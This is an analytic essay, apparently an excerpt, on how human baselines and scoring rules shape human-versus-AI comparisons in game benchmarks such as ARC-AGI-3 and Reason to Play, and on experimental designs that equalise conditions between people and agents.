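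Guessing both pairs by luck is very unlikely, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material, though not necessarily the answers. The foundation suspects that companies' models trained, intentionally or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles, but one reasoning trace can't establish this. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the correct reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Most new puzzles would then resemble one the model had practised.

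ARC-AGI-3's designers responded by keeping most of the games hidden and making the hidden games different from the public ones. Testing on the public games is still a problem. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. Because the model came out after the games, he treats the result only as evidence about the public set.

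Lenton and colleagues provide some evidence that memorising the public games isn't the main explanation for high scores. They had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 write 28 new games that differed from the public ones, and kept 25. The model Kimi solved 28% of the levels in both the new and the public sets, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every level it played in both.

This evidence has limitations. Kimi's results on the new games also match its public results exactly within each of two subsets (31% and 24%), which suggests that the researchers selected and divided the games partly to get that match. Dropping only three games could have hidden a modest difference, but hardly a huge one. Claude's perfect score is on games that copies of the same model wrote, and no person has played them, so there is no human result for comparison.

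GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on the semi-private games is better evidence against simple memorisation. It doesn't rule out training on many similar games, which would teach skills that also work on the semi-private ones.

### Confound or part of the ability

Unequal experience is a confound if the comparison is meant to show that one player learns more from the same experience. But prior knowledge counts as part of a player's ability, just as a chess master's knowledge of openings does, when the claim is only that one player will do better on a new game.

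There are good reasons to treat knowledge as part of the ability. People can't set their knowledge aside, and much of its value comes from helping them in situations they haven't met. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that someone who has learned Frostbite can use the same understanding to pursue a completely new goal in the game. The 20-minute version of the platform game suggests that a test that removed all such knowledge would be a poor test of human intelligence.

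The case for calling prior experience a confound is strongest when it gives only narrow knowledge. A model trained on thousands of ARC-like games may deserve its high score on ARC-AGI-3, but readers want to know how it will handle other tasks. Its score predicts that less well than the same score from a person with no special preparation.

ARC Prize Foundation takes a middle position. It allows what psychologists call core knowledge, which is basic expectations about objects, space, simple physics and agents with goals, and tries to exclude everything learned from culture. This is a sensible boundary for a test of general learning, but it doesn't make players equal. In the platform game, losing knowledge about objects hurt people's performance most, and people have this knowledge from infancy. The foundation also writes that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a domain. Experiments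 by Dubey and colleagues suggest that this is true only while the domain fits expectations so basic that people don't notice relying on them.

The narrower a player's prior knowledge, the less a good score supports a claim about learning new things. This narrowness seems a better guide than the amount of knowledge. People's knowledge of objects would help in almost any game. EMPA's vocabulary helps with one family of games, EfficientZero's warm-up with one game, and a replay of human moves only with the exact levels in the recording. The language models in *Reason to Play* are hard to classify this way because their training text could include both broad knowledge and narrow exposure.

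Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring how play changes with practice. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, had people and language-model agents play three strategy games repeatedly. In the study's small version of Othello, for example, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, which often weakens their position later. People shifted fairly steadily from such tempting moves to better ones. The agents, which used methods meant to let them learn from their own past games, made erratic gains that often didn't last. Comparing each player with its own earlier play reduces the effect of a head start, but a player that starts near the best possible play has little room to improve.

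## Counting actions against a human baseline

A benchmark that ranks models needs a standard beyond each player's own earlier play. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions people took the first time they played the same games. An agent's score therefore also depends on who those people were, how long they had, and whose results the foundation kept.

### The scoring formula

ARC Prize Foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count reasoning, tool calls or retries within the model as actions, but Rodionov notes that restarting a level does count.

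Let *h*ᵢ be the human baseline for level *i* and *a*ᵢ the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The level score is

*S*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. Later levels count for more, because the game score is an average weighted by level number:

*E* = Σ *i* · *S*ᵢ / Σ *i*.

The game score also can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight of all levels. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

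Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and fails the last one.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The limit for completing four levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't change this score.

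The agent finished four of the five levels but scored 36.7%, which a reader might take to mean that it got only about a third of the way through. It lost 33.3 points for failing the last level and another 30 for taking twice as many actions as people on two other levels. Without the squaring, it would have scored 46.7%.

The foundation's paper also assumes five levels in its formula, but the games have at least six. The last level makes up 29% of the score in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level one.

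### Two versions of the cap

The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the rule stated beside it. The formula caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 before squaring it, so a very fast agent could score 1.15², or 132%, on a level. But the text says that level scores run from 0% to 115%. The scoring documentation also gives 1.15 as the maximum for a level, and Banwait treats 115% as the limit too.

If an agent takes half as many actions as the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and twice as many on the fifth, it scores 85% under the documentation's rule and 96.5% under the printed formula. Anyone who recalculates scores from the paper could therefore get the wrong score for an agent that beats the baseline on some levels.

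Under either version, fast play on some levels makes up for slow play on others. With the documentation's cap, an agent that earned the maximum on the first four levels of the example game would still score 100% if it took 59 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 50. ARC Prize Foundation says a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level. That isn't quite true under its own rules, although an agent with a perfect score can't have been far behind on many levels.

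### Why count actions

The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new. In its paper, it lists resources a player might use, including data, time, computing power and risk, and makes an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions.

The best argument for counting actions is that players get information about the game by acting, so a player that wins in fewer actions has needed less experience. ARC Prize Foundation contrasts this with measures of how much computation a system used, which don't show how much it had to try. People and programs also take the same kind of action in these games, whereas it's hard to compare a person's effort with a model's computation.

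Counting actions also penalises blind search. Random play wins the first level of LS20 about once in 355 tries, so a program with no understanding of the game would eventually complete it and get full credit on a benchmark that recorded only completed levels. This mattered in practice because the two best entries in the 2025 preview competition, StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel, both explored as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

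Results from stronger models have weakened this argument somewhat. The foundation had expected that models might solve games but need far more exploration than people. It now reports that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally finishes within the range of human efficiency. If models mostly either fail or play efficiently, a simple count of completed levels would rank them in nearly the same order, though finding this pattern required counting actions.

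#### The objection to squaring

momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that squaring punishes slower-than-human play for no reason. Together with the extra weight on hard levels, this makes the score informative mainly when an agent is already close to human performance. The foundation does give a reason, which is that an agent taking twice as many actions as people would otherwise get 50%, too high a score for such wasteful play. But momom2 is right about the effect on weaker agents. One that takes three times as many actions as people scores 11% on a level, and one that takes four times as many scores 6%, so a real difference between them almost disappears.

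Models scored so badly at first mainly because they failed to complete levels, not because of the squaring. Since a model is limited to five times the human median number of actions, any level it completes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. The highest score in the foundation's April 2026 paper was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6, so that model can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

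The foundation says the action limit makes a negligible difference to a model's score, because squaring leaves so little credit for slow play. This is true of the level where the limit stops the model, but the levels come in sequence, so the model also loses its chance at the later ones. A model stopped on level 2 of a five-level game loses levels 3 to 5, which carry 12 of the 15 units of weight.

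### Thinking, tools, time and money

When only actions are counted, an agent gets the same score whether it reasons for a second or an hour before each move. This helps a player for whom thinking is easier than acting. A person can often learn what a key does more easily by pressing it than by imagining the result. A model can consider many moves in its reasoning and submit only one.

Tools make this advantage larger. Once Banwait's agent has worked out a scene, it writes search programs in Python, uses them to plan a whole route, and then plays it in one go. It completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, and on those levels its median action count was 0.77 times the human baseline. RHAE penalises blind search in the game, but it does not count the search these programs do in a simulation of the game, where they may have examined thousands of positions.

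A defender of the measure could reply that an agent can't imitate a game until it has learned the rules, which is what the benchmark tests. This is a good reply if the question is how much experience an agent needs, but not if the question is how efficient the agent is overall. The official tests also avoid part of the problem, since the foundation doesn't give models code tools by default.

#### The cost of a game

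The foundation publishes costs alongside scores. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. The foundation calculates a human cost of $12.78 per game before bonuses by dividing the lowest session fee, $115, by about nine games per session. By this calculation, Astra cost about 37 times as much per game as a person.

That ratio is approximate. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each, which puts the fee at $19 per game rather than $12.78. The difference may come from very short plays, which the foundation doesn't count as attempts. People also fail more often than Astra. They solved 42% of the public games they attempted, so even at $12.78 per attempt, each solved game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. Astra scored 99.9% at about $342 per game in the Provider Adapter harness,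 which gives it a better memory. That is about ten times the cost of a person, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

The foundation also gives a much lower estimate of the human cost, based on the electricity a brain would use. At 20 watts for 90 minutes and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a session costs 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. The foundation considers this closer to what an AI's cost measures, but the estimate covers only the brain's energy, while a model's retail price also has to cover hardware, staff and profit. A fair comparison of energy would need the electricity Astra used, which the foundation doesn't report.

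A run with more reasoning can cost less. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $905 per game and scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. At maximum effort, it cost about half as much and scored 62.7%. This is probably because the model has to process the conversation again for every action, so a few well-considered moves can cost less than many quick ones. Action counts may therefore be a rough indicator of cost, at least for this model in this harness.

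Each of Astra's twelve published runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, so either the policy is out of date or the foundation made an exception.

### The people behind the baseline

The participants in the San Francisco sessions had varied jobs, ages and levels of education, and the foundation didn't select them for skill at puzzles. It tested them in small groups on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

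This is a better human study than most AI benchmarks have, but the participants weren't a random sample of the population. They lived near San Francisco and were free to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre on a weekday. The foundation describes the people who tried each game as a "small uncontrolled panel".

The paper also gives a different number of participants (486) from the foundation's announcement of the data (458). Excluded sessions might account for the difference, since the foundation removed people who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, but the foundation doesn't confirm this.

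The definition of an attempt may also leave out some failures. An attempt had to include more than 30 actions and last less than 30 minutes. Taken literally, this excludes anyone who gave up within 30 actions, and perhaps anyone who reached the 30-minute limit. Most of these people would have failed, so excluding them would make the games look easier than they were.

### What "100% solvable" means

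The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. It kept a game only if at least two people had solved it independently. If a game failed this test, the developers studied recordings to see where people got stuck, revised the game and could have it tested again. The 100% figure is therefore a result of how the foundation selected games, and it doesn't measure how many of them a typical person can solve.

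Nor does the two-person rule guarantee that a game is easy. If each of ten people has a probability *p* of solving a game, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

This comes to 26% for a game that only one person in ten could solve and 62% for a game that one in five could solve. A studio that tests hundreds of candidate games would probably keep a fair number that most people can't finish.

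Only two of 14 players solved the public game BP35, though four more completed eight of its nine levels. Only two of 12 solved SP80, while all ten solved R11L. Across the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. In 16 of the games, at least five people finished every level.

The foundation's earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had the same problem. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, the leaderboard listed humans at 100% because at least two people had solved each task, but on average people solved at most about 53% of the semi-private tasks. The human score for ARC-AGI-1, 98%, came from one person who had attempted all 100 private tasks. The two scores made ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, although the foundation had designed it to be harder.

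#### How the average person would score

At launch, the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% drew a lot of attention, but the human figure is the share of games that at least one person solved, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", a term researchers usually use for trying different analyses until one gives the result they want.

A fairer comparison would score people the same way as models. OpenAI did this and estimated the average tester's score on the public games at 48%. momom2 estimated the average person's score at between 40% and 80%, using the graphs in the paper and help from Claude.

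OpenAI doesn't explain its calculation, but the published results make it plausible. For five of the public games, the foundation lists how many levels each player completed. If all the players had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score across the five games would have been 67%. Many took more actions than the baseline, so an average of around 50% seems reasonable.

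Even after this correction, the early models are far behind, scoring less than 1% against the average tester's 48%. The correction matters much more for current models. A model that scores 60% on the public games would probably be ahead of the average tester, even though its leaderboard score looks well below human level.

We can't extend the 48% to the semi-private games, where the official scores come from, because the foundation has released step-by-step human data only for the public set. It also contradicts itself about which set is harder, describing the private games as significantly more difficult in its paper but saying the opposite in its testing policy.

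### A median of those who finished

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When an even number of people finish, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. With four finishers, the baseline is the third-lowest count, and with two, it is the higher count.

People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. Suppose ten people try a level, four finish in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions, and six never finish. The baseline is 60, which describes a typical player among those who finished. If we ranked all ten people and put those who failed last, the person in the middle would not have finished the level.

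This makes the baseline demanding on hard levels, where only the strongest players remain. A level can therefore have a low action count because it is easy or because everyone who found it hard dropped out. Using the higher of the two middle action counts makes the baseline a little more lenient, most noticeably when few players finish.

AI GameStore's human players were 106 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and Han and colleagues use the median score among everyone who played each game. Weak players therefore lower the human baseline, whereas ARC-AGI-3 omits players who never finish a level from the calculation. Neither choice is wrong, but "human level" means a typical player on AI GameStore and a typical successful player on ARC-AGI-3.

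The people who restarted levels to improve on their own solutions may also have made the baseline easier for AI to beat. The paper describes counting all the actions a player takes on first exposure to a game. If the human counts include the moves before a restart, these people raised their totals by trying to be efficient.

#### From second place to the median

The baseline used to be harder to match. The foundation first used the second-best of ten players and gave no credit for beating that person, according to The Decoder's launch article, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It switched to the median and raised the cap from 100% to 115% on April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

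The foundation gave two reasons. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. A lucky player could then set a baseline that skill alone couldn't match. The foundation also noticed that someone could easily beat the baseline on all levels but one and still score below 100%, because beating the baseline earned no extra credit.

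The change matters most for agents close to human level. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 70 actions. An agent that takes 30 would have scored (24/30)², or 64%, under the old rule but scores 100% under the new one. The foundation reported that the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but models at the time scored below 1%, so a more lenient baseline could add little. It could easily add many points to the score of a model that completes most levels.

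There is little reason for concern that the foundation changed the scoring rule after publishing results. It made the change before any model in its published results was near the human baseline, and the new rule made the test easier for AI.

### Fewer actions on 96% of levels

GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. The foundation concludes that Astra surpassed human parity on the benchmark's measure of action efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the same result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

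The foundation's summary says that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human", but the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. The summary therefore understates Astra's performance on levels that most people couldn't finish, where beating the baseline is harder than beating the median tester.

Beating the median by a wide margin also doesn't show that Astra was better than the best people. The foundation records the fewest actions that any first-time player needed on each level, which is a much harder standard. Several models now have main scores close to 100%, so a comparison with that record would be more informative.

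"Parity" fairly describes the number of actions Astra took, which is a strong result. It doesn't describe cost, because Astra was far more expensive per game, and the action count provides no evidence about speed.

### One model at 65% and 87%

The scores in *Reason to Play* depend even more on what goes into the denominator. Botos and colleagues report solve rates in the main text and again in a per-game table. The two sets of rates match for humans but differ for nearly all the AI agents.

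| Player | Main text | Average in the per-game table |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% (1,303 of 1,728) | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% (70 of 108) | 87% |
| EMPA | 64% (104 of 162) | 54% |
| DDQN | 28% (225 of 792) | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% (12 of 108) | 50% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is ten points behind people and barely ahead of EMPA in the main text, but eleven points ahead of people and 33 points ahead of EMPA in the table.

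For the language models, most of the difference comes from levels they never reached, which the main text counts as unsolved and the table apparently leaves out. We can check this because each of a model's twelve runs can include at most one level that the model reached but never won. DeepSeek V3.2 won 70 levels, so it reached at most 82 and won at least 85% of those it reached. For Qwen3.5-9B, which won 12 levels, the same calculation gives at least 12 of 24, or 50%. Both results are very close to the table, which averages across games instead of pooling all the levels.

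The table's method favors weak players because levels they never reach don't count against them. A model that wins one level per run and then gets stuck on the next has a solve rate of 50%, however many levels remain. In Avoid George, a game about keeping citizens calm, Qwen3.5-9B has a solve rate of 100%, compared with 63% for people. The model apparently won the only level it reached, while people tried all nine.

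EMPA's figures move in the opposite direction, probably because the table weights each game equally and EMPA did very badly in Bait, Zelda and Lemmings. When results are this uneven, an average over games can differ a lot from an average over levels.

#### The same player under different rules

The rule for moving on affects the scores as well. Imagine a player who can win every level of a game except the fourth.

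| Rule | Levels won | Denominator | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on after a fixed time | 8 | all 9 levels | 89% |
| Win to move on, unreached levels count as failures | 3 | all 9 levels | 33% |
| Win to move on, unreached levels left out | 3 | 4 levels reached | 75% |

The player's ability is the same in each row. The main text of *Reason to Play* compares people under the first rule with models under the second.

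Having to stop at the first failure could lower people's scores a lot. If they had an independent 75% chance of winning each level, they would win an average of 2.8 levels out of nine, or 31%. The real figure would be higher, because someone who is good at one level is usually good at the next, and because people without a time limit would have won some of the levels they failed. But the calculation shows that we can't use people's ten-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 to judge who was better at the games.

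The denominator for the human solve rate is uncertain. The main text gives 1,728 levels, which matches 32 people each playing six games of nine levels. A separate table, on levels that ended without a win, uses a total of 1,857. The paper doesn't explain the extra 129, but the solve rate is about 75% either way.

#### Excluding human trials afterwards

Botos and colleagues applied the models' rule to people by excluding all of a person's play after the first level they didn't win twice in a row. They also ignored any further attempts at a level once the person had won it twice in a row.

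If a participant masters levels 1 to 3, fails level 4 and wins level 5 easily, the exclusion removes the win on level 5, because a model that failed level 4 would not have reached it. This matters because the levels in these games don't get steadily harder. A win on level 5 could mean that the person learned from level 4, or just that level 5 was easier.

The exclusion makes the comparison of progress through levels much more even. With it, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B closely follow the human curve throughout the 1,600-step budget. But the researchers didn't apply it to every number. The human solve rates in the per-game table match the share of *all* levels that people won, including those that came after a failure.

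The sixty-second limit still affects the result. Someone who first won a level after fifty seconds had ten seconds left to win it again, and a repeat win took people a median of 32 steps. If the minute ran out first, the exclusion counts that person as stuck and discards everything they did afterwards, whereas a model in the same position could have kept playing.

The overall solve rates therefore favour people, who could skip a level they couldn't win, while the progress curves favour the models, which had no time limit. The exclusion also leaves fewer people at each later level, and only the fastest learners remain.

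## Study designs that control for unequal conditions

Botos and colleagues had to discard some of their human data because the people had played under different rules from the models. Researchers can avoid this by planning the human and model tests together. They can put every player in the same environment, limit the models to human conditions, limit people to the models' conditions, or test each player under several conditions and report the range of results. Each approach still leaves some differences.

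### One environment for every player

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents on 40 tasks in a simulated 3D arena. The agents came from a 2019 competition, and most of them used reinforcement learning. In each task, the player moves around the arena to collect balls of "fruit" and loses points as time passes. The tasks copy psychologists' experiments on animals, such as tests of whether an animal remembers food after it goes out of sight.

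Children and agents did about equally well when they only had to navigate. The agents did significantly worse than the children when they had to take a detour, work out by elimination where the food was, or keep track of hidden food. The navigation result suggests that trouble seeing the arena or steering was not the main cause of this gap, since it should have hurt the agents on the simple tasks too.

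The children and the agents both did badly on tasks that required tools. Without the children's results, a reader would probably have concluded that the agents lacked an ability that any child has. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a simulated task can be harder than the real one it copies, for instance because of the controls, so researchers need to check that people can do the simulated version.

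The shared arena gave the agents and the children the same objects, physics and scoring. Neither group had practised the tasks, since the competition's developers knew which objects could appear but not what the tasks would be. But sharing an environment can't equalise prior experience. The agents had trained with those objects, while the children had spent years among real walls and ramps.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks as children and found that the children did better. These models are long out of date, but the harness is a good example of how much conditions can differ within a shared environment. The model received a picture, with its health and reward as text, and replied with a short script, such as a command to turn 90 degrees and then go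 forward. It could reason in a "Think" command, and the harness kept the whole episode in its context.

However, the model received no visual input while a script ran, so during a long script it could miss the moment when food rolled behind a wall. A child watches the arena continuously and can change direction halfway. Mecattaf and colleagues chose scripts because asking the model for an action on every frame would have cost too much.

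*CogArena* (2026) extends the idea of a shared environment to online psychology experiments. AI agents take these experiments through the kind of interface that human participants use, instead of a text version written for models. Agents could complete an experiment without reproducing the behaviour patterns that people reliably show in it. Using the same interface removes a difference in format, but it can place an extra demand on agents, which have to operate controls designed for human hands and eyes.

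### Limiting the machine to human conditions

The best-known attempts to limit a machine come from commercial video games, where computers have advantages in speed and precision. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of these attempts. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in private matches, when it could observe the whole map at once except for areas that the game hides. A person sees only the part under the camera. DeepMind then made AlphaStar move a camera too, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. A single match with a modified program can't show whether the camera caused the loss.

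DeepMind also limited how often AlphaStar could act, but critics objected that it was still too efficient at controlling many units at once. A limit on the rate of actions doesn't remove that advantage, because a program can place every action precisely, while a person acting at the same speed wastes some clicks.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public. Its reaction time was 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. This delay removed one advantage over human players but left at least two others. OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight as data, which a person can get only by clicking on the units one by one. It could also choose an ability and a target directly, without steering a mouse. The AI researcher Mike Cook observed that some of its well-timed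 moves looked impossible for people despite the delay.

Researchers still use this approach. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) paired people with AI partners in a game and limited the partners' action frequency to that of average human players. The limit is easy to justify there because the study compared AI partners with one another, and a partner that moved at superhuman speed could have raised the team's score without cooperating better.

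#### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues sort complaints about such contests into seven categories.

| Category | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Input | What each player can perceive |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones |
| Knowledge | Access to facts about the game that others compiled, such as opening books |
| Compute | Processing power, energy or cost |
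| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and other states |
| Common sense | General knowledge, such as that coins are usually good |

The list predates today's language-model agents. It has no separate category for instructions or for what a player can remember between moves, although both can greatly change a language model's score.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, though they say unequal contests can still be valuable. Their conclusion follows if fairness means equality in all seven categories, but most studies don't need that much equality. Researchers studying how well players discover rules have to account for differences that could affect rule discovery, but they can ignore others, such as the human's need to eat.

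They also notice a double standard. Competitions between people usually regulate input and output, for example through weight classes, and treat the rest as skill. We praise a chess player who knows more openings or handles pressure better, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. Whether these advantages are unfair depends on the claim being made, as it does with prior experience.

### Limiting people to the machine's conditions

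Experimenters can also take away advantages that people usually have. Webson and colleagues gave people misleading prompts written for models, and Dubey and colleagues hid familiar objects in a game.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a smaller restriction, which removed people's feedback advantage in the newspaper puzzle Connections. Players sort 16 words into four groups and normally learn after each guess whether a group is right. The language models in the study had to give all four groups at once, so the researchers also gave people only one try. Conditions still differed in other ways, because people read a shortened version of the models' instructions and each novice got some practice by playing about 8 to 12 puzzles. The 17 participants were volunteers from among the researchers' peers, and only 5 were regular or expert players.

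Removing people's memory is much harder. Something like the relay suggested earlier, in which a new person takes over after a few moves, has been tried with programmers. Goldhaber and Evans's *solving math problems by relay* reports a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers each spent ten minutes working on mathematical problems. Each person left notes and code for the next, who had not seen any of the work before taking over. This resembles a language model whose harness clears its context but keeps its notes.

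The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the relay probably wasted a lot of effort. We can't say how much, because nobody worked alone on the same problems as a control, and the volunteers' time was spread unevenly.

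The failures are informative even without a control. One participant sometimes found ten pages of notes with no clear next step and used up the whole turn reading them. In another case, 41 people worked on a problem in turn and none of them found the error, which was in a single line of code. Participants made the most progress when the previous person had left a small task that they could do without understanding the whole problem. Poor notes may similarly cause a low score after a context reset, in people as well as in models.

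A relay doesn't exactly match a context reset, because it brings in a different person each time, while a model keeps the same skills and habits after a reset. People also aren't used to working in relays, and Goldhaber and Evans suggest that practised teams might do much better. Restricting people can replace one disadvantage with another, so experimenters should let them get used to the restriction before counting their scores.

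### Reporting a range

A single human score can hide how much people depend on the test conditions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured this with 960 questions about images, drawn from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after the image or before it as well. These are the average scores of the 100 people who took the test online:

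| | Question only after the image | Question before the image too |
|---|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

The researchers also tested 20 models that accept images. Thirteen beat people who had only a glimpse of the image and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people in the easiest condition. So six models did better than people in every condition, and seven did worse in every condition. For the other seven, the result depends on how the experimenters tested people. Someone who saw only one human score could not tell which models were in that last group.

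The range doesn't show the best that people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people averaged 60.6% in the easiest condition, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the published one covers the full benchmark and uses its original answer options. However, participants in the new study also couldn't zoom in, so they may have been unable to see some of the details. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing zoom for such questions or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

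The same is true of models. ARC Prize Foundation reports separate scores from two harnesses, but someone may later build a better one. Reporting a range of results also makes it easy to choose a convenient comparison afterwards, such as the best model result against the worst human one. Researchers can prevent this by naming the main comparison before they collect the data.

Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer after an 80-millisecond glimpse, or in one of the other conditions. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 points for people. An experimenter who wants to limit a model therefore has to restrict what it receives, because telling it to imagine the restriction doesn't work.

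### An experiment with a new grid game

One experiment can combine these approaches. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language-model agent works out the rules of an unfamiliar game as well as people do, and also want to test a reinforcement-learning agent. They write four versions of a turn-based grid game, each with six levels and its own hidden rules.

Some conditions are the same for human and AI players. Nothing in the game moves until the player acts. Each player gets up to 200 actions per level and then moves on, and every unfinished level counts as a failure. The instructions say that the score depends first on levels won and then on the number of actions, and human players' bonuses follow the same rule.

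The researchers vary five other conditions.

| Factor | Person | Language-model agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Controls and scoring, with or without hints | The same two texts | Reward only |
| Format | Picture or list of objects | Picture or list of objects | Pixels or stack of grids |
| History | Own memory, with or without an exact log of the game | Own earlier reasoning, with or without an exact log | Last frame or last eight frames |
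| Reasoning | Always possible | On or off | Search on or off |
| Practice | None or two practice games | None or the same two games, kept in the context | None or training on the same two games |

People and the language model share two levels of every factor except reasoning, so the researchers can compare them directly in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions.

People can't forget a hint or undo their practice, so each person gets only one combination of hint and practice, which requires four groups. The format and the log can change from one game to the next, so each person plays all four versions of the game, each with a different combination of format and log. The researchers rotate the order so that every version appears equally often in every condition. Kang and colleagues used a similar rotation, with 96 versions of their test session. With 240 people, the design produces 960 plays, or 60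 in each of the 16 conditions.

The language model follows the same schedules, and its harness keeps its reasoning from earlier games because people will remember their own. Both sides will learn things in the first game that help in the next. The researchers can check how much this matters by analyzing everyone's first game separately.

#### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
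|---|---|
| Who is better at working out the rules? | People and the model in the same condition |
| Does the format favour one side? | What each gains from a picture instead of a list |
| Do hints replace knowledge that people already have? | What each gains from hints |
| Does the model depend on an exact record? | What each gains from the log |
| Who benefits more from practice? | What each gains from the practice games |
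| How much do the agents depend on planning? | The model with and without reasoning, and the reinforcement-learning agent with and without search |
| How much experience does each player need? | Levels won against total actions, including practice and training |

For the four questions about gains, let *M* be the share of levels the model wins and *H* the share people win, with 1 for the condition that includes the help and 0 for the one that doesn't. The difference between their gains is

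*D* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*H*₁ − *H*₀).

Suppose hints raise the model's score from 40% to 60% and people's from 70% to 75%. Then *D* = 20 − 5 = 15 points, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. Half the original gap would then come from the model's greater need for hints. The levels have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, because people who already win 95% of them can gain at most 5 points.

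Each comparison also has to change only one condition. In a test of agents that operate text-based programs, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a lower completion rate with images than with text. But the image condition also used a different evaluator, so the difference can't be attributed to the images alone.

The reinforcement-learning agent will probably win very little in 200 actions, so the researchers should run it a second time with no limit and plot its progress against all the actions it has taken, including those in training. The same graph can then show its results alongside the other participants' and make clear how many more actions it took.

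#### Why the factors have to vary together

A smaller experiment would start from one basic condition and change one factor at a time. With four shared factors, it would need 5 conditions instead of 16, but it would not detect cases where the effect of one factor depends on another.

The effect of one condition can depend on another. On the image questions, reading the question first raised people's scores by 1.8 points when they had only a glimpse of the image and by 5.2 points when they had time to look. Researchers who had tested only the brief glimpse would have concluded that reading the question first hardly mattered. In ARC-AGI-3, including a picture appeared to raise scores by 34 points in a harness with a short memory, but by almost nothing in one with a long memory and better tools.

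Varying all the factors together also makes better use of the participants, because every play helps to measure the effect of every factor. To estimate the effect of hints, the researchers compare the 480 plays with hints to the 480 without. If they spread the same 960 plays over 5 conditions, each comparison would have only 192 plays on each side.

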